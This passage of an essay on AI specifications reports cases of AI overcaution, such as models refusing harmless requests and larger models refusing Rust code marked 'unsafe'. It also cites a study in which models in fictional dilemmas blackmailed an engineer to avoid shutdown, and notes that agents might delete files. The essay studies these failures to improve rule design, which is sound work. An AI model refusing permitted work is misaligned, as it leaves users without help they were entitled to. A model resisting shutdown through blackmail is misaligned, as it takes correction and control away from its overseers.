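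Specific rules have worked well where designers know exactly what they want. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024) wrote detailed rules about refusals, such as that a refusal shouldn't be judgemental, and used a language model's grades against those rules as the reward. The resulting model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. The two methods differ in more than their level of detail, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. But Mu and colleagues give a plausible reason why they would help, which is that human raters without precise instructions can teach a model to be too cautious.

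General principles may still be useful alongside specific rules. *STAR-S* (2026) trains models to reason about a set of safety rules. When the researchers removed the general rules from the set, the models refused more harmless requests and didn't become significantly safer. The general rules probably kept the models from applying the specific ones too widely.

Detailed rules also help outsiders scrutinise what a model is meant to do, regardless of how well the model follows them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants to put intended behaviour in a form that outsiders can read, inspect and debate. Zhang and colleagues could test OpenAI's models against the company's rules only because it had published them. They would have found no contradictions in a one-line principle, but the models would still have had to resolve the same dilemmas.

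### Adding reasons

Recent experiments suggest that explaining a rule can help, even though it makes the specification longer and so demands more of the model's attention. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three kinds of example for teaching a model to turn down harmful requests: a statement of refusal alone, the reason for refusing alone, and both together. Models trained on the reasons alone consistently refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The same thing happened when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and reasons written for the particular request worked best.

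Examples that gave both a reason and a refusal did worse than those that gave only the reason. A fixed refusal may teach a model to react to how a request looks instead of to what would make it harmful, which the reason explains. If so, the extra sentence hurt performance by suggesting a false rule, since it was too short to crowd out other content. The experiment used sample answers, though, and a written rulebook could have different effects.

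Anthropic has come to a similar view about its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier finding that AI models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's shorter post about this work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, concludes that in alignment training data "the reasons matter more than the actions". Anthropic is describing its own methods, so this conclusion deserves some caution until others repeat the experiments.

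For the disk-space agent, a reason might be "Keep these records because the tax office can ask for them for seven years." An agent with only the rule might protect the listed folder but delete a copy of the same records saved elsewhere. The reason gives it a way to recognise the copy. A false reason could mislead it just as widely, so a designer who isn't sure why a rule exists should say so.

### More capable agents

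As agents improve, the three problems will probably change in different ways. Crowding should ease, since GPT-4o handled 19 requirements better than the smaller Llama model. But none of these studies tested an agent following hundreds of rules over weeks of work.

More capable models don't always interpret rules better. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for code that used "unsafe", a normal feature of the Rust programming language. The larger models refused the request, apparently mistaking the feature for a security risk, while the smaller versions helped.

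Conflicts between rules may become more serious when a model can act, because a person can ignore a model's answer in a conversation, but an agent might delete files. Anthropic found that training mostly on chat had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but not for agents using tools. When it ran a smaller version of that training, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and then levelled off. Good compliance in conversation is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow the same rules.

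False detail is the most worrying of the three, because better optimisation makes the harm worse, as it did in the railway example.

None of these experiments could measure the effect of a detail that nobody had thought of. Booth and colleagues could mark reward functions as wrong because their task had a correct one-line objective, and Yang and colleagues could count neglected requirements because they had written the list. A designer working on a real objective has no known correct answer or complete list of requirements to check against, and a more capable agent will reach more situations that the designer never considered.
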